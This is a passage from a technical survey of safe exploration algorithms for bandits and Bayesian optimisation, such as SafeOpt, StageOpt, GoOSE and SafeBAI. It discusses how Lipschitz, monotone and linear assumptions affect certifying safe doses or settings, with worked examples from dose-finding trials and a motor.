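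Berkenkamp and colleagues observe that SafeOpt mostly expands the certified set early in a run, because the most uncertain candidates usually lie at the set's edge. Later, SafeOpt alternates between expanding the set and comparing the benefits of the actions in it.

A simpler method runs an ordinary bandit algorithm but restricts it to certified actions. Sui and colleagues tested this on 100 random functions, each from 100 different seeds, and found that it had higher regret on average than SafeOpt. It sometimes ignored actions at the edge of the certified set because their rewards were low, although trying them would have let it certify better ones.

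*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* suggests that this matters most when the reward and the constraint are different functions. In simulations where they were separate random functions, a standard optimiser confined to the certified set did very poorly. When one random function served as both, the confined optimiser did about as well as SafeOpt, because the edge of the set often looked promising anyway. Dose trials resemble the case with separate functions, since benefit and toxicity are different quantities.

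Sui and colleagues also ran SafeOpt on real film ratings, with the average rating as the safety threshold. It very rarely recommended a film the user had rated below the threshold, while an unrestricted bandit algorithm recommended one much sooner. For one user who liked *Return of the Jedi*, the unrestricted algorithm's fourth suggestion was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which fell below the threshold.

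### What SafeOpt guarantees

Suppose g is Lipschitz with constant L, the functions have bounded RKHS norm, the seed is safe and β_t is large enough for the confidence intervals to hold. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action that SafeOpt tries is safe. In addition, the benefit of its recommended action is within ε of the best in R̄_ε(S₀) once the number of rounds T satisfies

T/(β_T·γ_T) ≥ C·(|R| + 1)/ε².

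The symbols have the following meanings.

- β_T is the square of the multiplier on the model's standard deviation in round T, so a larger β_T means wider intervals.
- γ_T is the information gain after T observations.
- |R| is the number of actions in R̄₀(S₀), the set that a learner could reach without noise.
- ε is the accuracy that the learner wants.
- C = 8/log(1 + 1/σ²), where σ is the noise scale. It grows as the observations become noisier.

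The benchmark uses R̄_ε(S₀), while the count uses the larger set R̄₀(S₀). With lucky data, the learner may certify some actions outside R̄_ε(S₀), but it cannot certify any outside R̄₀(S₀) as long as its confidence bounds hold.

The proof divides the run into stages during which the certified set does not change. SafeOpt always picks the candidate with the widest interval, so after n rounds of a stage the widest interval has width at most √(C·β_T·γ_T/n). This width drops to ε within C·β_T·γ_T/ε² rounds. At that point, either the certified set grows or it already contains all of R̄_ε(S₀). The set gains at least one action each time it grows, so it can grow at most |R| times. Allowing one more stage to settle on the best action gives |R| + 1 stages, and multiplying by the length of a stage gives the condition.

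This bound is very loose. Suppose there are 20 actions, all reachable, with σ = 0.5, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01, a norm bound of 1 and γ_T = 20. The formula for the multiplier in the section on Gaussian processes gives about 4.6, so β_T is about 21, and the theorem requires about 4.4 million rounds. A learner could get the same safety guarantee and accuracy without using the model, by testing each certified action separately until both of that action's intervals were 0.1 wide. This would take about 1,800 trials per action, or 36,000 in total.

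Most of the difference comes from the proof, which discards all earlier trials whenever the certified set grows and allows for another full-length stage. In practice, SafeOpt keeps its data and also learns about neighbouring actions from each trial. The theorem shows that SafeOpt eventually succeeds, but it poorly predicts how long that will take. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove a similar condition for separate reward and constraint functions. In their version, γ counts every measurement, so a round that measures both benefit and harm counts twice.

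The width of the intervals is another obstacle. The original paper used β_t = 2B + 300·γ_t·log³(t/δ), where B bounds the squared norm. With γ_t = 20 and δ = 0.01, the multiplier is about 6,100 after a million rounds, which makes the intervals far too wide for the learner to certify anything useful. Later theory gives the much smaller multiplier used above, about 4.6. Even so, Fiedler and colleagues report that, as far as they know, all earlier implementations of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the theoretical intervals with rules of thumb. Those implementations lose the safety guarantee, so an experiment without violations is evidence about that implementation on that problem and does not confirm the theorem.

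### StageOpt

To choose the widest interval, SafeOpt compares uncertainty about harm with uncertainty about benefit. This comparison means little if one is measured as a temperature and the other as a gripping force. StageOpt, the algorithm in the 2018 paper by Sui and colleagues, avoids the comparison by splitting the run into two stages.

In the first stage, StageOpt tries only expanders, always choosing the one with the most uncertain harm, until none of their intervals is wider than ε. In the second stage, it runs a standard upper-confidence-bound algorithm on the benefits of the certified actions. The first stage has the same length bound as SafeOpt, and the bound for the second does not grow with |R|. Splitting the run also lets a clinic ask patients only about comfort at first and measure the benefit of treatment later.

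In simulations of 100 rounds each, StageOpt's certified set grew at least as fast as SafeOpt's, and it found good actions sooner. Sui and colleagues also used a version of StageOpt to choose electrode patterns for a tetraplegic patient relearning to grip. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, it chose no unsafe pattern. After 300 to 400 trials, the physicians were confident it had found the whole safe region, and after about 400, its patterns were clearly better than the best one the physicians had chosen. But this was a single patient, and the method assumes that the patient's response does not improve over time, so some of the late gain could reflect recovery during the ten weeks.

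### GoOSE

StageOpt and SafeOpt try to certify every action they can reach, including ones that could not be the best. For example, if the motor's output clearly peaks at speed 1, a learner gains nothing by using a million trials to find the vibration limit near speed 2. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, by Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, introduces GoOSE, which is designed to avoid such unnecessary trials.

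GoOSE can be added to any bandit algorithm, including one that ignores safety. It maintains two sets of actions. The pessimistic set contains the actions it has certified as safe, and the optimistic set contains those it might still be able to certify. To find the optimistic set, it applies the rule repeatedly, replacing the upper bound on harm with ℓ(x) + ε, the lower bound plus the accuracy.

The bandit algorithm suggests an action from the optimistic set. If GoOSE has already certified the action, the learner tries it. If not, GoOSE looks for certified actions that could help certify the suggestion, directly or through actions in between, and tries the most uncertain of them. It repeats this until it has certified the suggestion or removed it from the optimistic set. If it removes the suggestion, the bandit algorithm suggests another action.

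In each round, GoOSE also applies the certification rule repeatedly until it can certify no more actions with the current data. The Gaussian process model bounds untried actions too, so the bound on action 2 may certify action 3 before the learner has tried action 2. If each action in a chain of m actions certifies the next in this way, GoOSE certifies the whole chain in one round, while a method that applies the rule once per round takes m − 1 rounds.

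In the worst case, GoOSE needs about as many safety trials as SafeOpt's theorem allows, with |R| in place of |R| + 1. It uses that many only if the bandit algorithm's suggestions require them. Apart from these trials, the bandit algorithm behaves as if it had started with a fixed safe set, so any regret guarantee it has on that set carries over. The set contains every action reachable with accuracy ε and only actions reachable without noise.

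Turchetta and colleagues found that GoOSE reached low regret faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt on random functions, especially in two dimensions, where the edge of the safe set contains many irrelevant actions. In simulations of a rover exploring Mars, GoOSE found a first safe path to its goal with 30% of the samples an undirected method needed. These experiments used a fixed multiplier of 3 and certified actions from the model's intervals without L, so they support GoOSE's strategy for choosing trials but do not test its Lipschitz-based guarantee.

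### Reachability without a Lipschitz constant

The set R̄_ε(S₀) depends on the Lipschitz constant L, so it does not describe what a method can reach if the method certifies actions as safe directly from the model's upper bound on their harm. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* defines its model-based reachable set as follows.

A Gaussian process model fitted to some data is well behaved if its confidence intervals have contained the true harm of every action in every round so far. For a set S of safe actions, the new R_ε(S) contains every action that *all* well-behaved models would certify once their uncertainty on S is at most ε. As before, applying R_ε repeatedly from the seed gives the reachable set. The definition covers every possible data set, so the reachable set does not depend on which trials a particular learner chose.

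The paper's algorithm also calculates how much a trial at x would reveal about whether some other action z is safe, and picks the x and z for which this is greatest, rather than trying the most uncertain expander. It separately calculates how much each trial would reveal about the best reward, then runs the trial with the larger of the two values. On a finite list of actions, choosing trials by the safety calculation alone leads the learner to certify the whole model-based reachable set with probability at least 1 − δ.

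The information-based method helps when some observations are noisier than others. SafeOpt compares only the widths of the intervals, so it may keep trying actions in a noisy region where each outcome provides little information. In simulations with four and six settings and two equally good regions, one noisier than the other, the information-based method found high rewards in fewer trials than methods that use SafeOpt's selection rule.

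A model-based reachable set can also extend across an unsafe gap, because the model may link actions that are far apart. If an engineer modeled a response with a periodic kernel of period 4, evidence about action 1 would count equally for action 5, even if action 3 were dangerous. With a Lipschitz bound alone, evidence about action 1 could never show that action 5 is safe when action 3 is dangerous. With the periodic kernel, that inference depends on the response actually repeating every 4 units.

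## What does monotonicity add to a Lipschitz bound?

A Lipschitz bound allows harm to rise whether the action increases or decreases. But doctors testing a drug usually expect toxicity to rise with the dose, even for targeted cancer drugs whose benefit may level off.

### What one safe dose proves

Suppose g is monotone and a learner has tried doses a and b, with a below b. For any dose x between them,

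ℓ(a) ≤ g(a) ≤ g(x) ≤ g(b) ≤ u(b),

where ℓ and u are the lower and upper confidence bounds. The two tried doses therefore bracket the toxicity of every dose in between. The upper bound also holds for all doses below a, so evidence that b is safe makes every lower dose safe, however far away it is.

Monotonicity gives no upper bound on toxicity above the highest dose tried. Toxicity might stay at 0.10 just beyond that dose or jump to 0.90, and both responses are monotone. Without a Lipschitz bound, a learner that assumes monotonicity therefore faces the Heaven or Hell problem at every higher dose, and stage-wise safety confines it to its seed and the doses below, whatever data it collects.

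For example, suppose the upper bounds on toxicity are 0.10 at dose 0.2 and 0.20 at dose 0.6, with L = 1 and τ = 0.33. The table shows the resulting upper bounds for four untried doses.

| Untried dose | Lipschitz only | Monotone only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | none | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | none | 0.40 |

With the Lipschitz bound alone, the learner cannot certify dose 0.45, although it has shown that a lower dose and a higher dose are safe. Toxicity could rise to 0.35 between those two doses and fall again, which monotonicity rules out. At dose 0.7, only the Lipschitz bound helps. With both assumptions, the learner can certify every dose up to 0.73.

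The certified set is then a single range starting at the lowest dose, and only trials near the top of the range can extend it. If toxicity rises strictly with dose and doses can take any value in a continuous range, the learner can get arbitrarily close to the threshold dose by measuring more precisely. No dose above the threshold is safe, so the best reachable dose is as good as the best safe dose, up to the accuracy of the measurements.

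### Finding the threshold when overdoses are allowed

Monotonicity helps a learner much more if it may try unsafe doses. In a *thresholding bandit*, the learner has a list of K doses and must find where toxicity crosses τ. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) points out that this learner may test any dose at any time without penalty. Results for this problem show how much monotonicity helps when safety doesn't restrict the trials.

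*Thresholding Bandit for Dose-ranging* asks how many patients a trial needs to identify the dose whose toxicity is closest to τ, with error probability at most δ. For two doses with toxicities g₁ < g₂ and normal noise of standard deviation 1, the number is about log(1/δ) times

- 8/(2τ − g₁ − g₂)² if the learner knows that toxicity rises, and
- 8/min{(2τ − g₁ − g₂)², (g₂ − g₁)²} if it does not.

These figures are exact in the limit of small δ. If a learner knows that toxicity rises with dose, it only has to decide whether the midpoint of the two toxicities lies above or below τ. If the midpoint lies above, the lower dose is closer to τ. Without that knowledge, the learner may also have to find out which dose is more toxic.

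With toxicities of 0.10 and 0.20 and τ = 0.33, the first formula gives about 62 patients and the second gives 800, so monotonicity reduces the number by a factor of 13. With toxicities of 0.20 and 0.50, both formulas give 5,000. Monotonicity does not reduce the number whenever τ lies between the two toxicities.

For a longer list, the number of patients in the monotone case depends only on the closest dose and its two neighbours. The paper's bounds do not contain K, but this too holds only as δ shrinks to zero. According to the paper, K should matter for moderate values of δ.

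Simulations with an error target of 10% show the same contrast. With six doses whose mean toxicity scores were 0.5, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 5 and a threshold of 1, one algorithm needed 3,913 trials on average without the monotone assumption and 483 with it. Without the assumption, the algorithm uses most of its trials to distinguish 1.1 from 1.2. With scores of 1, 2 and 2.5 and a threshold of 1.55, the same algorithm needed 3,064 trials without the assumption and 2,959 with it. This problem is hard because 1 and 2 are almost equally far from the threshold, and knowing their order does not help.

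The paper also considers a goal closer to a safe learner's, finding the highest dose with toxicity *below* τ. The most efficient design splits patients between that dose and the next one up, in inverse proportion to the squared distance of each dose's toxicity from τ. It gives the higher dose to a fifth of the patients if the two toxicities are 0.28 and 0.43, and to half of them if the toxicities are 0.28 and 0.38. A learner bound by stage-wise safety can't give the higher dose, which is the more informative of the two, because its toxicity exceeds τ.

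Cheshire, Menard and Carpentier (2020), in *The Influence of Shape Constraints on the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, fix the number of patients T instead. The learner must label every dose as above or below τ, and its loss is the distance from τ of the worst dose it mislabels. In the worst case, and up to constants, the best achievable loss is

- √(K·log K/T) without any assumption on shape, and
- √(log K/T) if toxicity rises with the dose.

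For a given accuracy, monotonicity thus reduces the number of patients needed by a factor of about K. Dose trials usually compare three to ten doses, so the saving is modest. With 100 doses and 10,000 patients, the two formulas give losses of about 0.21 without monotonicity and 0.02 with it.

Without the monotone assumption, giving each dose to the same number of patients is already optimal. With it, the learner can use a binary search, but a plain one uses more patients than necessary. An error at a dose whose average response is close to τ makes every later step search the wrong range, so each step has to be very reliable. The algorithm of Cheshire and colleagues can recover from such errors. At each step it tests the two ends and the middle of the current range. If τ no longer lies between the averages at the ends, it returns to the previous, wider range. After about 6·log K steps, it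 collects the doses that looked close to the crossing and returns their median.

The result carries over to a continuous range of doses with a monotone and Lipschitz toxicity curve, for which the best loss is √(log T/T). The Lipschitz condition matters little here, because the learner uses it only to replace the continuous range with a fine grid. The loss depends on the number of doses K only through log K, so even a very fine grid adds little to it.

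*Threshold-Based Optimal Arm Selection in Monotonic Bandits* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for regret, deriving lower bounds that depend only on the actions next to the threshold. Its algorithms approach these bounds in simulations, but the paper does not prove that they attain them.

### Cautious dosing without a certificate

Trial designers worry about overdoses, so some designs raise the dose slowly. The best known is the "3+3" design, which *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials* (Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere, 2019) describes as still common in practice. Three patients receive the lowest dose. If none suffers a toxic effect, the next three receive the next higher dose. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of these three is affected. In all other cases, the trial stops and recommends the dose below.

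Six patients prove very little. At a dose that harms half of all patients, the rule still moves up with probability

0.5³ + 3·0.5³·0.5³ ≈ 0.17.

Aziz and colleagues study an alternative, Thompson sampling, which gives each patient a random dose, choosing each dose with probability equal to its current chance of being the best. For the simplest version, which treats the doses as unrelated, they prove that the number of patients who receive any given wrong dose grows only as the logarithm of the trial's size. To use monotonicity, they fit a logistic curve that can only rise. The versions with this curve typically beat established designs in simulations, but the researchers did not prove a rate for them.

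Plain Thompson sampling can jump to a very high dose, which the paper describes as ethically unacceptable. One variant therefore restricts the choice to doses already tried and the next dose up. It also excludes any dose with more than an 80% probability of being more toxic than the target dose.

Raising the dose one level at a time makes sense if toxicity cannot jump much between neighbouring doses, which is effectively a Lipschitz assumption. Monotonicity does not justify the practice, because it implies only that the next dose up is less toxic than the ones above it, and that dose could still be far too toxic.

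### SafeBAI-Monotonic

Wang and colleagues state both assumptions openly and prove a safety guarantee from them. In their problem, a scientist has d drugs and can give each at any dose. The scientist wants the drug with the greatest benefit at its own threshold dose. The algorithm, SafeBAI-Monotonic, has to name the best drug and does not have to find its best dose. (BAI stands for best-arm identification, the problem of finding the best option in as few trials as possible.)

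For each drug i, toxicity g_i strictly increases with the dose and is Lipschitz with constant 1. Benefit f_i never decreases as the dose rises. The learner starts with one safe dose per drug. Fixing the constant at 1 loses no generality because the learner can rescale the doses. If the true constant is 4, for example, it can measure doses in units a quarter of the size.

At a dose a, the learner collects enough outcomes to make the average toxicity ĝ(a) correct to within ε. It then moves to

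a′ = a + τ − ĝ(a) − ε.

This is the certification rule from the previous section with L = 1, since ĝ(a) + ε is the upper confidence bound on g(a). The same proof shows that a′ is safe as long as ĝ(a) is within ε of g(a). To make all its estimates this accurate at once with probability 1 − δ, the algorithm uses 2σ²·log(8t²/δ)/ε² outcomes for its t-th estimate, so each new estimate has a smaller chance of error than the last.

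Halving ε quadruples the number of trials at each dose, so the learner should do it only when necessary. The step is τ − ĝ(a) − ε, so a smaller ε would hardly lengthen it while τ − ĝ(a) is much larger than ε. SafeBAI-Monotonic therefore keeps ε fixed while τ − ĝ(a) > 2ε, which makes every step longer than ε. Once this condition fails for all remaining drugs, it halves ε.

The motor from the previous section shows the pattern. Its vibration is 0.5a at speed a and the limit is 1, so the fastest safe speed is 2. The table assumes the averages happen to be exact. Its counts come from the simpler formula for a single estimate, 2σ²·log(2/δ)/ε², with σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. The algorithm's counts are larger and grow with t.

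| ε | Trials per speed | Speeds tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 11 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 42 | 0, 0.75, 1.13 |
| 1/8 | 170 | 1.13, 1.44, 1.59 |
| 1/16 | 678 | 1.59, 1.73, 1.80 |

Each level tests the same number of speeds but needs four times as many trials per speed as the level before, so the last level accounts for about three quarters of the 2,700 trials.

### Why the learner has to go slightly over the limit

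The learner has not needed monotonicity so far, but it does need it to reject a drug. To reject one, the learner must show that the drug's benefit at its threshold dose is lower than another drug's, which requires an *upper* bound on that benefit. Doses below the threshold cannot provide this bound, because the benefit may keep rising as the dose increases.

The obstacle is that toxicity may be nearly flat just below τ. Suppose that τ = 0.33, that drug A is known to help 60% of patients at its threshold dose, and that drug B at dose a helps a fraction a of patients, up to 90%. There are two possible toxicity curves for drug B in this example.

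- In world 1, toxicity equals the dose, so the threshold dose is 0.33 and drug B helps at most 33% of patients safely.
- In world 2, toxicity equals the dose up to 0.329 and then rises so slowly that it reaches 0.33 only at dose 2. Drug B can then safely help 90%.

Drug A is the better choice in world 1 and drug B in world 2. A learner in world 1 that respects the limit never goes above dose 0.33, and up to that dose the two toxicity curves differ by at most 0.001. Telling them apart would take millions of patients. No trial is large enough to rule out every version of world 2, because the bend could always lie even closer to the threshold, so the learner can never reject drug B.

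Wang and colleagues therefore allow doses with toxicity up to τ + ε_safe, where the user chooses ε_safe. With ε_safe = 0.05, the learner may try dose 0.38. Its toxicity is 0.38 in world 1 and about 0.33 in world 2, a difference the learner could detect with about 4,200 patients. In world 2 the allowance also lets the learner cross the flat stretch. Toxicity there stays at least about 0.05 below the raised limit, so the learner's steps do not shrink to zero as they would under the original limit.

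The paper proves that the algorithm tries only doses whose toxicity is at most τ + ε_safe. If no dose may exceed a toxicity of 0.33, the doctors can set τ to 0.28 and ε_safe to 0.05. All doses then stay within that limit, but the algorithm compares the drugs at a toxicity of 0.28, and their ranking could be different at 0.33.

### Searching from above

For each drug, the learner keeps a second dose b alongside the safe dose a. It raises b by the same rule as a, but with the toxicity limit τ replaced by τ + ε_safe, so the toxicity of b never exceeds this higher limit. Once ĝ(b) − ε ≥ τ, b must lie at or above the threshold dose. Because benefit never falls as the dose rises, f(b) is then an upper bound on the drug's benefit at any safe dose.

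This happens by the time ε has fallen to about ε_safe/8, so a small allowance requires many patients. With ε_safe = 1/16, the learner may have to reduce ε to 1/128, which takes about 43,000 patients per dose even by the simpler formula used for the motor.

The bound may still be loose, because b may lie well above the threshold dose. Each time the learner halves ε, it tries to lower b. It tests the midpoint between a and b, and if toxicity there is provably at least τ, the midpoint becomes the new b. If not, the learner moves halfway towards b and tests again, stopping once it is within ε of b.

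Every dose the learner tries in these tests is lower than the old b, so by monotonicity its toxicity is also below the raised limit, and testing it requires no new certificate. The learner can search this range freely, much as a thresholding bandit searches the whole list.

The learner drops drug i when it has found such a dose b_i and, for some other drug j,

f̂_i(b_i) + 2ε ≤ f̂_j(a_j),

where f̂ is an average observed benefit, also correct to within ε. The two errors can add up to at most 2ε, so the inequality implies f_i(b_i) ≤ f_j(a_j). The benefit of drug i at its threshold dose is at most f_i(b_i), and that of drug j is at least f_j(a_j), so drug i cannot be the unique best drug.

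Suppose ε = 0.05, drug j has helped 60% of patients at a safe dose, and drug i has helped 45% at a dose above its threshold. Since 0.45 + 0.10 is less than 0.60, the learner drops drug i without locating either threshold dose exactly. SafeOpt would keep extending drug i's safe range.

### An assumption that would make the overshoot unnecessary

World 2 is possible only because toxicity can be almost flat. Suppose instead that the learner knows that toxicity rises by at least m per unit of dose, and that benefit rises by at most L_f per unit. At a safe dose a, the remaining margin is at most τ − ℓ(a), so the threshold dose is at most (τ − ℓ(a))/m higher. The benefit there is therefore at most

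u_f(a) + L_f·(τ − ℓ(a))/m,

where u_f(a) is the upper confidence bound on benefit at dose a. Everything in this formula comes from a dose within the original limit.

For example, suppose m = 0.5 and L_f = 1. If toxicity at dose a is at least 0.29 and benefit is at most 0.40, the threshold dose is at most 0.08 above a and the benefit there is at most 0.48, so a drug that helps 60% of patients is certainly better. With m = 0.01, the threshold dose could be 4 units above a, and the bound on benefit would be useless.

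The derivation needs both conditions, because the threshold dose could be anywhere above a without a minimum slope, and the drug could suddenly start to work just before the threshold if its benefit were not Lipschitz. The learner also needs m and L_f in advance. An m that is too large could make it reject the best drug, but would not make any dose unsafe, because the learner never uses m to choose a dose. A straight-line response is a special case with enough of this structure that the companion algorithm, SafeBAI-Linear, needs no overshoot.

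### How many trials it takes

With probability at least 1 − δ, SafeBAI-Monotonic identifies the best drug and keeps every dose within the raised limit. The general bound on the number of trials is the sum, over all drugs and levels of ε, of the number of doses tested times 1/ε². The number of doses tested depends on the distance between the doses with toxicities τ − 6ε and τ − ε, which the learner covers in steps of at least ε. This distance is longer when the toxicity curve is flatter.

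To get a more readable bound, Wang and colleagues assume in their Corollary 2 that toxicity has a slope of at least m around the threshold. The algorithm does not need to know m. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of trials is then at most

log(1/δ) · Σ [1 + 1/m³ + (1 + 1/m)·D_i²/ε_safe²]/Δ_i² + Σ (initial climb of drug i).

Here D_i is the threshold dose of drug i, and Δ_i is the difference in benefit between the best drug and drug i, each at its threshold dose. The first sum leaves out the best drug. The initial climb is the distance from the seed to doses whose toxicity is within 1/2 of the original limit and of the raised one.

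The paper uses L for 1/m, the inverse of the smallest slope, which can be confused with the Lipschitz constant. The Lipschitz constant limits the largest slope and equals 1 throughout. A large L in the corollary means that toxicity is nearly flat somewhere near the threshold.

The allowance ε_safe often dominates the bound. With Δ_i = 0.1, D_i = 3, m = 0.5 and ε_safe = 0.1, the term for drug i is about 270,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving ε_safe raises it to about 1.1 million, as does lowering m from 0.5 to 0.1.

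Some of this cost probably comes from the proof. D_i measures the threshold dose from zero on the dose scale, so moving the zero point changes the bound but not the algorithm's behavior. The corollary also relies on conditions beyond the algorithm's basic assumptions. Its proof uses a benefit with Lipschitz constant 1 and requires toxicity to take every value from τ − 1.5 up to τ + ε_safe. As stated, the corollary does not cover a toxicity that is a probability, because τ − 1.5 would be negative, but the general bound still applies. Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound only for straight-line responses, so how far the monotone bound is from the best possible remains open.

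### A simulated drug trial

Wang and colleagues compared SafeBAI-Monotonic with SafeOpt on 3, 5, 10 and 20 simulated drugs, with 20 runs for each number. Toxicity and benefit followed logistic curves, and the toxicity limit was 0.3. Both algorithms found the best drug in every run and gave no unsafe dose. SafeBAI-Monotonic needed about half as many evaluations as SafeOpt for each number of drugs.

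The set-up is an odd model of a drug trial. Every drug had toxicity 1/(1 + e^(−a)) at dose a, so toxicity at dose 0 was 0.5, which is above the limit. The safe doses were negative, below about −0.85, and the algorithms started at −3. These numbers would make sense as logarithms of doses, but the paper calls them dosages.

The choice between the drugs was also easy. The best drug's benefit was close to 0.5 at every dose in the range, and the benefit of the others was practically zero at every safe dose. Dropping the worse drugs early helps an algorithm most in such a case, and the saving might be smaller if the drugs were close or if their ranking changed as the dose rose.

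SafeOpt was also at a disadvantage because of its stopping rule. It is not designed to identify the best drug, so Wang and colleagues let it stop only when it had finished looking for every safe dose that could still be optimal and one drug was provably better than the rest. It therefore had to continue even after the best drug was clear. Both algorithms also used simpler confidence bounds than the ones in their theorems, including a fixed multiplier of 3 for SafeOpt. The absence of unsafe doses is thus specific to these curves and settings. For example, the toxicity curve never has a slope above 0.25, but SafeBAI-Monotonic allowed for a slope of 1, so its steps were at most about a quarter as long as they could safely have been.

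## What does a linear or otherwise known response curve add?

Monotonicity and a Lipschitz bound limit how harm can vary with the dose, but they leave most of the curve undetermined. A learner that knows the form of the curve has much less to learn. If harm is proportional to the dose, so that g(a) = μa, the slope μ is the only unknown, and the learner can use trials at a low dose to estimate μ and therefore the threshold.

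### Locating the threshold from a low dose

The threshold dose is τ/μ. Suppose the learner gives dose a until the average harm is within ε of the truth. Dividing the average by a gives an estimate μ̂ that is within ε/a of μ, so the threshold dose lies between

τ/(μ̂ + ε/a) and τ/(μ̂ − ε/a).

Every dose up to the lower figure is safe, and every dose above the upper figure is unsafe. (If μ̂ − ε/a is zero or negative, there is no upper figure yet.)

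In the motor example, vibration at speed a is 0.5a, the limit is 1 and the fastest safe speed is 2. The learner now knows that vibration is proportional to speed and that speed 0.5 is safe. After 1,060 trials at that speed, ε is 0.05. If the average measurement is exact, the slope must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so the learner can immediately certify speeds up to 1.67 and rule out speeds above 2.5 as unsafe. With only the Lipschitz bound L = 1, the same trials would certify speeds up to 1.2 and would not show that any speed is unsafe.

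Another 1,060 trials at speed 1.67 narrow the range for the threshold to between 1.89 and 2.13. Trials at higher speeds give a more accurate estimate of the slope because the learner divides the same error by a larger speed. At speed 0.05 it would need 100 times as many trials as at speed 0.5 for the same accuracy. At speed 0 it would learn nothing about the slope, since vibration there is zero whatever the slope is.

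Because of noise, certifying speeds close to the threshold still takes many trials. Even if every average is off by as much as its interval allows, three rounds of trials, at speeds 0.5, 1.43 and 1.9, certify speed 1.99 after about 470,000 trials. The Lipschitz learner needed roughly 3 million to get equally close. Even more useful than this saving, the known form rules out a flat stretch just below the threshold, which could delay a Lipschitz learner almost indefinitely.

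The risk is that the learner now extrapolates far beyond its data. Suppose vibration is really 0.25a², which also reaches the limit at speed 2. After the same 1,060 trials at speed 0.5, a learner that assumes a straight line would certify speed 4.4, where vibration is almost five times the limit. The Lipschitz rule with L = 1 would stop at 1.39, where vibration is 0.48. (A response that starts at zero and bends the other way, levelling off, makes the straight-line learner too cautious but not unsafe.)

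### The cost of comparing drugs

Wang and colleagues use straight lines to work out how many trials it takes to find the best of several drugs. Drug i at dose a has average benefit θ_i·a and average harm μ_i·a, so its best safe benefit is τθ_i/μ_i. Let Δ_i be the amount by which this falls short of the best drug's figure, and let θ* and μ* be the best drug's slopes. If the noise is normal with variance 1 and doses have no upper limit, any algorithm that names the best drug with error probability at most δ needs on average at least

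(2/3)·log(1/(2.4δ)) · Σ [1 + (θ*/μ*)² + (θ_i/μ_i)²]/Δ_i²

trials, where the sum leaves out the best drug.

The 1 in the numerator comes from comparing rewards, as in ordinary bandit problems. The terms (θ*/μ*)² and (θ_i/μ_i)² come from locating the two drugs' thresholds. Suppose the learner tests a drug at its threshold dose, and the measured average benefit and harm are each off by ε. The error in benefit changes the estimated best benefit by ε. The error in harm shifts the estimated threshold dose by about ε/μ_i, which changes the estimated best benefit by θ_i·ε/μ_i. If a drug provides three units of benefit per unit of harm, its threshold term is therefore 3² = 9, nine times the term for comparing rewards.

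The bound applies even to a learner that is allowed to give any safe dose from the first trial, so it does not include the trials needed to certify doses one after another. A learner that has to certify doses itself might need many more trials.

Wang and colleagues propose an algorithm for this problem called SafeBAI-Linear. It starts with a known safe dose above zero for each drug, sets ε = 1/2, and then repeats the following steps.

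1. It gives each remaining drug at its current safe dose a until the average benefit and the average harm are both within ε of the truth.
2. It divides both averages by a to estimate the slopes θ_i and μ_i, each to within ε/a.
3. It raises the safe dose to τ/(μ̂_i + ε/a) and computes the dose τ/(μ̂_i − ε/a), which is at or above the threshold.
4. It multiplies the new safe dose by the lowest plausible θ_i to get a lower bound on the drug's best safe benefit, and the unsafe dose by the highest plausible θ_i to get an upper bound.
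5. It drops every drug whose upper bound is below another drug's lower bound, and halves ε.

For example, let τ = 1 and suppose the learner has tested two drugs at dose 0.5 with ε = 1/16, so each slope is accurate to within 0.125. Drug A has estimated slopes of 1 for both benefit and harm, so its lower bound is (1/1.125) × 0.875 = 0.78. Drug B has an estimated benefit slope of 0.9 and harm slope of 1.5, so its upper bound is (1/1.375) × 1.025 = 0.75. The learner can drop drug B without ever giving an unsafe dose, because it calculates the benefit at such a dose instead. SafeBAI-Monotonic, by contrast, has to exceed the limit slightly to get an upper bound.

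When every drug's largest available dose is unsafe, the number of trials SafeBAI-Linear needs matches the lower bound up to constants, logarithms and some extra terms that do not depend on the gaps Δ_i. Certifying doses therefore adds little when the drugs are hard to tell apart. (If a drug's largest dose is safe, the learner does not have to locate its threshold, but it must still show that this dose lies below it.)

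The extra terms are much larger than the main term on easier problems. With τ = 1 and seed doses that cause a harm of 0.1, they come to about 7,900 per drug, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the main term is about 15 for a drug with drug B's slopes and a gap of 0.4. The main term is larger only for gaps below about 0.02. Much of the 7,900 probably comes from looseness in the proof. Again ignoring constants and logarithms, about 400 trials are enough to estimate the seed's harm to within 0.05, which lets the learner raise the dose at least fivefold.

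Wang and colleagues tested SafeBAI-Linear on 5, 10 and 20 options with τ = 1. The best option had a safe benefit of 1, the runner-up 0.6 and all the others 0.2. They compared it with SafeOpt and with Safe-LTS, a Thompson sampling algorithm for linear constraints. All three algorithms always found the best option and never tried an unsafe value. The number of trials grew in proportion to the number of options, and SafeBAI-Linear needed far fewer trials than the other two. The lower bound grows in the same way, and with δ = 0.01 and the experiment's noise variance of 0.5, it is about 30, 50 and 90 trials for 5, 10 and 20 options.

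Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to trials that the other algorithms use to find the largest safe value of poor options. Those algorithms can waste many trials this way in the largest problem, because 18 of its 20 options are poor. SafeOpt needed an added stopping rule, as it did in the simulated drug trial, and so did Safe-LTS.

### Linear constraints on several settings

An action may be a list x of d numbers, such as the doses of d drugs given together. In a linear model, its benefit is θ·x = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d·x_d and its harm is μ·x. The learner has to keep μ·x at or below τ in every round.

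Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, study a version in which the learner observes only a loss, never the harm. A known matrix converts the unknown coefficients of the loss into those of the harm. They have in mind systems such as power grids, where prices influence demand and demand must not exceed the grid's capacity. Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, has two phases.

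In the exploration phase, the learner tries random actions from a small region around zero. These actions are safe even if the unknown coefficients are as large as their known upper limit. In the second phase, the learner keeps the set of coefficient values that fit the data. It certifies the actions that would be safe under all of these values and plays the certified action whose loss could be lowest.

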